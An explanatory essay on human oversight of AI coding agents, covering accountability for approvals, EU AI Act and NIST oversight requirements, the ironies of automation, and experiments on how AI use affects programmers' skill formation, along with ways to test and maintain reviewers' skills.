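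These examples show that oversight can work, but not that it works in any particular team. A team can meet Green's demand by testing its reviewers with planted defects before it treats their approval as a safeguard. If the reviewers catch few of the defects, the manager cannot use the approval step to justify giving the agent more access.

The other criticism, made by Madeleine Clare Elish in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), is that a person who had little control over an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure and protect the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. An indicator light showed that the controls had sent a valve the signal to close, but the valve had stuck open, and much of the blame fell on the operators.

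The Friday approver could easily end up in this position. If the refund code failed, the record would show who had approved it, but perhaps not who had set the deadline. Following GitLab's advice to name one person who answers for the outcome makes this more likely if that person has no power to stop the release.

People with no real choice may also see themselves as less responsible. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw an AI system in a scenario that ended in a drone crash. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their actions and the crash. Elish's concern is that other people will blame such overseers anyway.

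Leaving the name out would not solve the problem Elish raises. Aleti and colleagues warn that agents can obscure who is responsible for a failure, and if nobody has to answer for a change, everyone can assume that somebody else checked it. Sterz and colleagues also allow that several people can share responsibility. On their account, a release manager who could overrule the approver and knew how little time the review had been given would be responsible too.

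Osmani suggests recording the checks, the evidence and the accountable person for each accepted change. To protect the approver as well, the record should include the time available, the parts nobody read and any decision to overrule an objection. The team should ask beforehand whether the named person could stop the change and would have the information to know when to stop it. If not, the team should name someone else or change the conditions.

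A badly designed record of the assessor's decisions can discourage rejections. Sterz and colleagues point out that people who must file a report whenever they override a system may stop overriding it. Requiring a short explanation for approvals as well as rejections would remove this incentive to approve.

### Legal and official requirements

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for high-risk AI systems. Article 14 applies to providers, the companies that develop these systems or put them on the market. They must design each system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As appropriate to the system, overseers must be able to:

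- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop it safely.

Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. Deployers must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk.

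Most of these duties concern power and information. Training and support may help with self-control, but neither article directly forbids a bonus for approving quickly. Article 14 comes closest to requiring independent approval in its rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two qualified people have separately verified it, with some exceptions for policing, migration and border control.

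These articles apply to high-risk AI systems, a category that covers listed uses, such as selecting job applicants and deciding who gets credit, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. They do not apply to coding agents in general. If a team uses an agent to build a hiring tool, the tool has to meet the requirements, but writing it does not make the agent high-risk. A company that used AI to evaluate its engineers' performance could become the deployer of a high-risk system.

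The high-risk duties have not yet started. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the EU has moved them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends, as a best practice, separating the people who build and use AI models from those who verify and validate them. It also calls for regular assessments that involve independent assessors or internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system. The framework covers AI systems, not the code that agents write, but a team could apply the same rule to pull requests by requiring approval from a colleague who took no part in the change, which excludes the director.

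## Keeping and training people who can fill the roles

An independent approver protects a product only if they can still recognise a fault. Engineers have mostly learned to recognise faults by writing and fixing code, which agents now do for them. Factories had a similar problem when computers took over from human operators.

### How operators lose practice

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses industrial plants and aircraft where a computer does the routine work and a person steps in when something goes wrong. Designers automate whatever they know how to automate, which leaves the operator with an arbitrary collection of harder tasks and little practice at them.

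Manual skill fades first. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments. After a long period of only watching, they may make it swing back and forth around the target, as an inexperienced operator does. But operators take over when something has already gone wrong, so they then need more skill than usual.

Knowledge fades too, because people remember best what they use often. They also learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, and classroom teaching can't replace that experience. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack them. Software companies could face the same shortage if they train fewer beginners. At Anthropic, juniors' share of technical hires has already fallen from 27% to 9%.

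Monitoring is no easier. Even a motivated person cannot watch a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. And if a company installs a computer because human judgement isn't good enough, the operator cannot reliably judge whether the computer is right.

*AI and the ironies of automation* applies this argument to people who monitor AI agents in office work. Parts of the argument are weaker for software. A pull request stays the same until somebody reads it, so an assessor doesn't have to watch it continuously. Engineers can rerun a failed test, compare the old code with the new, and restore the previous version. Bainbridge's operators sometimes arrived up to half an hour before a shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but a repository records much of what an engineer needs. Bainbridge also concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't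 under time pressure.

An outage removes some of these advantages, because customers are leaving while the engineer investigates. An engineer who can't interpret a fault also gains little from replaying it. The argument about knowledge therefore applies to software better than the argument about watching displays does.

Agents still need correcting often enough to keep many directors in practice, but that will change as agents improve. Bainbridge thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because people rarely have to step in.

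### Experiments on learning with AI

The best-known experiment on programmers is *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026). According to Anthropic's account, the participants were 52 mostly junior software engineers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. They had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. Half could use an AI assistant in a sidebar, which could see their code and write the correct answer on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

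The AI group averaged 50% and the group without AI averaged 67%, with the largest gap on debugging questions. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. Some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. People without AI made more mistakes with Trio and had to fix them alone, which may be how they learned to debug.

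Shen and Tamkin then sorted the AI users by how they had worked:

| Way of using AI | People | Average quiz score | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Delegated all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Started with questions, then delegated | 4 | 35% | 22 |
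| Had AI debug or check the code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

People who used AI to understand the code scored about as well as those who worked without it, or better. But they chose their own way of working, so they may have been more curious or capable to begin with. The 86% figure comes from only two people.

The paper's results are much narrower than the claim that AI makes its users slower and dumber, though Goedecke observed in *How does AI impact skill formation?* that people were treating the paper as proof of it. The study covered learning something new, not whether experienced engineers lose old skills, and the quiz came minutes after the task. Participants used an assistant that waited for questions, not an agent.

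No direct replication seems to have appeared, but similar experiments have had similar results. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 29 students programmed with AI and 26 without. The AI group scored higher on the coding task (89% against 69%) but lower on a later quiz about it. Twelve students in the AI group could not recall a single line of their own code, compared with one in the other group. The gap in quiz scores was the same 48 hours later, so the AI group had learned less initially rather than forgotten faster.

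Evidence from outside the laboratory is weaker. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found that how people practise shifted across successive cohorts in a way consistent with AI use, but did not establish that AI caused the change.

*(Im)Paired Programming* is closer to current work because it tested an agent. It had 54 computer science students build a small browser game, either with an agent that edited their files or with a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets. The chatbot users understood their programs much better, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. Agent users who approved changes file by file understood more than those who accepted everything automatically, but still less than the average chatbot user. Users also had a better understanding of shorter programs with fewer comments. These comparisons of habits are exploratory because there were only 27 agent users.

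In *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*, Sankaranarayanan (2026) tested a possible remedy for epistemic debt, the gap between how complex a program is and how well its developer understands it. *Vibe-GUIDE* (2026) uses a related term, comprehension debt, for the gap between what a team knows and what it needs to know to maintain its code.

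In the experiment, 78 novices in three equal groups had 90 minutes to build a course-enrolment application. One group worked by hand, and another could insert AI-written code with a click. The third group had to explain how each piece of AI code worked before inserting it. A second AI model graded the explanations and responded to those that were too shallow with guiding questions.

Sankaranarayanan then turned off the AI and planted a fault that made the application show a student as enrolled without waiting for the server to confirm it, so the course could vanish when the page reloaded. Within 30 minutes, 18 of the 26 people who had worked by hand repaired the fault, compared with 6 who had used AI freely and 16 who had explained the code first. Explaining the code added about 16 minutes to the building work, but that group finished building about 24 minutes sooner than the people who worked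 by hand.

The result probably overstates the benefit. The explanation prompt was about how the code handled "state updates" (how the application keeps track of changes), and the planted fault was in that part of the code. Some participants may have remembered where to look without understanding the rest. The people who worked by hand had also finished only 42% of the requirements, so they probably had less code to search. The study was one session with beginners, and its single author designed both the remedy and the test.

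Together, these studies make it fairly likely that beginners learn less when AI writes code they don't have to understand. None of them shows what happens to an engineer with ten years' experience who then directs agents for five years.

### Who keeps control

In *From Junior to Senior*, Feng, Yun and Wang (2026) compared how junior and senior engineers work with agents. They first asked five senior engineers to break down difficult tasks and identify the steps that needed judgement. The seniors then rated and revised the suggested tasks in writing through a Delphi process, a method for finding agreement among experts, and settled on a task involving a web application that froze without showing an error.

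Ten juniors, each with no more than a year's experience, had 30 minutes to find three bugs in an application built with the React framework, using Cursor. Five fixed all three, three fixed two, one fixed one, and one fixed none. The two who fixed the fewest both knew little about React. One relied heavily on the agent to make changes, while the other mostly avoided this and asked about concepts, but neither approach made up for the missing knowledge in the time they had.

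Five other seniors then reviewed the juniors' code and prompt histories without knowing whose they were. They praised small requests that produced changes a person could read, and juniors who asked how the code worked before changing it. One senior saw a "prompting spiral" in which a junior kept asking for fixes without reading the results.

The interviews suggest that company rules often determine who has control before an engineer types a prompt. Some companies ban agents and others require them, and 16 of the 20 participants said their employer encouraged AI use. Within those rules, control depended most on how familiar engineers were with the work. On familiar code, juniors and seniors both kept control by assigning the agent small tasks. On unfamiliar code, seniors tended to use AI for ideas or explanations and make the design decisions themselves. Juniors were more likely to trust the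 agent too much or to refuse its help.

After the task, the juniors' average confidence in coding without AI fell from 3.9 to 3.3 on a five-point scale. No comparison group did the task without AI, so the difficulty of the bugs may explain the drop.

A sample this small can show that a pattern exists, but not how common it is. Even if the ten juniors had been chosen at random, five successes would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 80%. Feng, Yun and Wang instead recruited people through LinkedIn and personal contacts. The seniors mostly described past work while the juniors did a live task, so the two groups aren't directly comparable. The study also dates from summer 2025, when agents were less capable.

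A larger study, *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026), offers some support. It examined 6,819 accepted pull requests written with agents. Developers on the edge of a project tended to merge changes even when checks were incomplete, while core developers did more to keep the code maintainable. The study left out rejected pull requests, so it misses cases in which review worked. Also, a newcomer to a project may still be an experienced engineer.

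### Skills and ways to test them

Each role needs different skills, although they overlap:

- A director needs to write a complete brief, divide the work, predict where an agent will fail and recognise when to stop it.
- A performer needs to read, write and debug code without help, and to judge when doing a step by hand would be better.
- An assessor needs to find faults, predict how code will behave, judge whether the tests are adequate and explain a rejection.

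Completeness matters more than technical vocabulary in a brief. *Educating the Agentic Engineer* describes a study of beginners' failed requests for code. Replacing their informal words with correct terms rarely helped, but requests that specified inputs, outputs and unusual cases were more likely to succeed. A team can test how well a director writes complete briefs by having a colleague list every question that a brief leaves open.

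The same paper treats anticipating an agent's failures as part of an engineer's job. To test it, a director can estimate the chance of success before each of 20 tasks. The Brier score, a measure often used for weather forecasts, then gives

score = average of (forecast − result)²

where the result is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so a lower score is better. Suppose the agent succeeds at 14 of the tasks. A director who says 70% every time scores 0.21 without distinguishing easy tasks from hard ones. Another says 90% for 14 tasks, of which 13 succeed, and 20% for the other six, of which one succeeds. That director scores about 0.09. Directors should also write down where they expect each failure, because a low forecast can be right for the wrong reason. After a change of model, they need to repeat the test.

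Performers can take a test like Sankaranarayanan's, in which a colleague breaks some code the performer recently delivered and the performer repairs it without an agent. Leaving the agent on could hide differences in skill. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, students with little background knowledge did as well as knowledgeable students on the first task if they had an agent, but they understood their code less. The four kinds of question Anthropic lists (debugging, code reading, code writing and concepts) can help a team find out which skill is weak.

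A few planted defects give only a rough estimate of an assessor's hit rate. Someone who finds 7 out of 10 could have a true hit rate from about 40% to 89%, and even for someone who finds 35 out of 50, the range is 56% to 81%. A team should therefore combine results over several months before judging an individual.

Bainbridge warned against deliberately raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Planting defects in daily work could likewise make assessors stop trusting the agent. A team can reduce this risk by saying in advance that it plants defects, revealing them after each review and leaving them out of the agent's error rate. It can avoid the problem by having assessors practice separately on old pull requests with known bugs. These exercises cannot cover kinds of fault that nobody has seen yet.

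### Ways to keep people in practice

| Remedy | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Explaining AI code before accepting it | One experiment with novices |
| AI tools designed for teaching | A randomised trial by the makers of one such tool |
| Protected hands-on work | Bainbridge's reasoning, and indirect support from experiments on learners |
| Practice on past faults | Bainbridge's reasoning about simulators |
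| Apprenticeship in reviewing | A small study in which seniors reviewed juniors' prompts |
| Rotation through the roles | A proposal |
| Changed university courses | A proposal based on existing research |

Explaining code before accepting it has the most direct support, despite the flaws in the experiment. But 72% of the people who had to do it called it annoying or an obstacle at first. A team could require it only from people who are new to a system, or only for code that handles money or personal data.

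The design of the tool matters too. In the trial of *AI Cosmos* (2026), a learning environment with an AI teacher, learners improved more than those who used a plain assistant with the same underlying model. This is encouraging for training courses, but the learners were not engineers trying to finish paid work.

Protected hands-on work is time set aside for people to solve problems without an agent. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator practice if a plant considered that laughable. Operators may welcome manual work. At one plant, they switched the process to manual at night unless a manager was present. An afternoon a week is 10% of an engineer's time, so the choice of work matters. Diagnosing a real fault is probably better practice than typing routine code, because the engineer has to explain the fault and then finds out whether the explanation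 was right.

A quicker habit is to write down a likely cause of a problem before asking the agent about it. This takes a minute or two and gives the engineer something to compare with the agent's answer. One of the seniors Feng, Yun and Wang interviewed complained that junior engineers often report that something is broken without suggesting why.

In an apprenticeship, a junior reviews a change, then a senior reviews the same change. They compare findings so the junior learns what they missed. This takes more of the senior's time when reviewers are already scarce, though it could reduce the shortage later.

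Feng, Yun and Wang propose a variation in which juniors submit two or three important prompts with their code and explain their approach. Some of the seniors said such records showed how a junior was thinking, while one compared examining them to questioning someone's use of Stack Overflow, a programming help site. The reviewers could spot bad habits in twelve minutes per junior, but the study did not test whether their feedback improved anyone's later work.

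Rotation gives each person regular practice in all three roles. In the online shop, an engineer might direct agents for two weeks, investigate faults for the next two and then assess colleagues' work. An engineer who has recently repaired the checkout should know what to look for when reviewing a change to it. But moving too often may prevent people from learning any part of the system well. An engineer who becomes the assessor also must not approve changes they directed earlier. None of the experiments above tested rotation, so a team that tries it should measure its effect by using the same skill tests before and after.

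Universities could prepare people before they join a team. *Educating the Agentic Engineer* proposes teaching students to specify, delegate and verify work, take responsibility for it, and keep learning as tools change. The curriculum would still include programming fundamentals, because people can't supervise what they don't understand. The paper cites a review of 58 studies of AI agents in programming education, about two-thirds of which reported that students learned superficially because they relied too much on the agents. These findings support changing how programming is taught, but the paper acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the proposed curriculum.

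### Which skills a team can let go

Few programmers still write assembly language, the low-level instructions for a processor, because compilers translate more readable languages into it. Feng, Yun and Wang suggest thinking of AI as another layer, like the compiler. They expect the next generation of senior engineers to stand out by knowing when human insight matters, not by coding without AI.

This argument is convincing for some skills. Anthropic expects remembering the syntax of functions to become less important than designing whole systems. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, agent users were worse at recalling and recognising their code and at identifying what parts of it were for, but there was no clear difference in predicting the effect of changing it. An assessor needs to predict the effects of changes more than to remember names, although the prediction questions may have been too easy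 to reveal a gap.

Agents also differ from compilers in the instructions they receive. A programming language has precise rules, and developers can normally rely on a compiler to follow them, but a brief in ordinary language leaves gaps, so somebody has to notice how the agent filled them. An engineer can test whether a program works without being able to read assembly, but won't think to test for two payment notices arriving at once without knowing that this can happen.

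A team can reasonably let a skill lapse if people can check the agent's work without it, no other necessary skill depends on it, and the team could find an expert before a failure did much harm. At the shop, remembering the code for a page's layout passes this test because anyone can see whether the page looks right, but understanding how simultaneous updates go wrong does not pass.

Not everyone has to keep every skill. A small number of compiler specialists can serve millions of programmers because those programmers all use the same few compilers. But no outside specialist knows the shop's own payment code, so at least two of its engineers should be able to repair that code without an agent.
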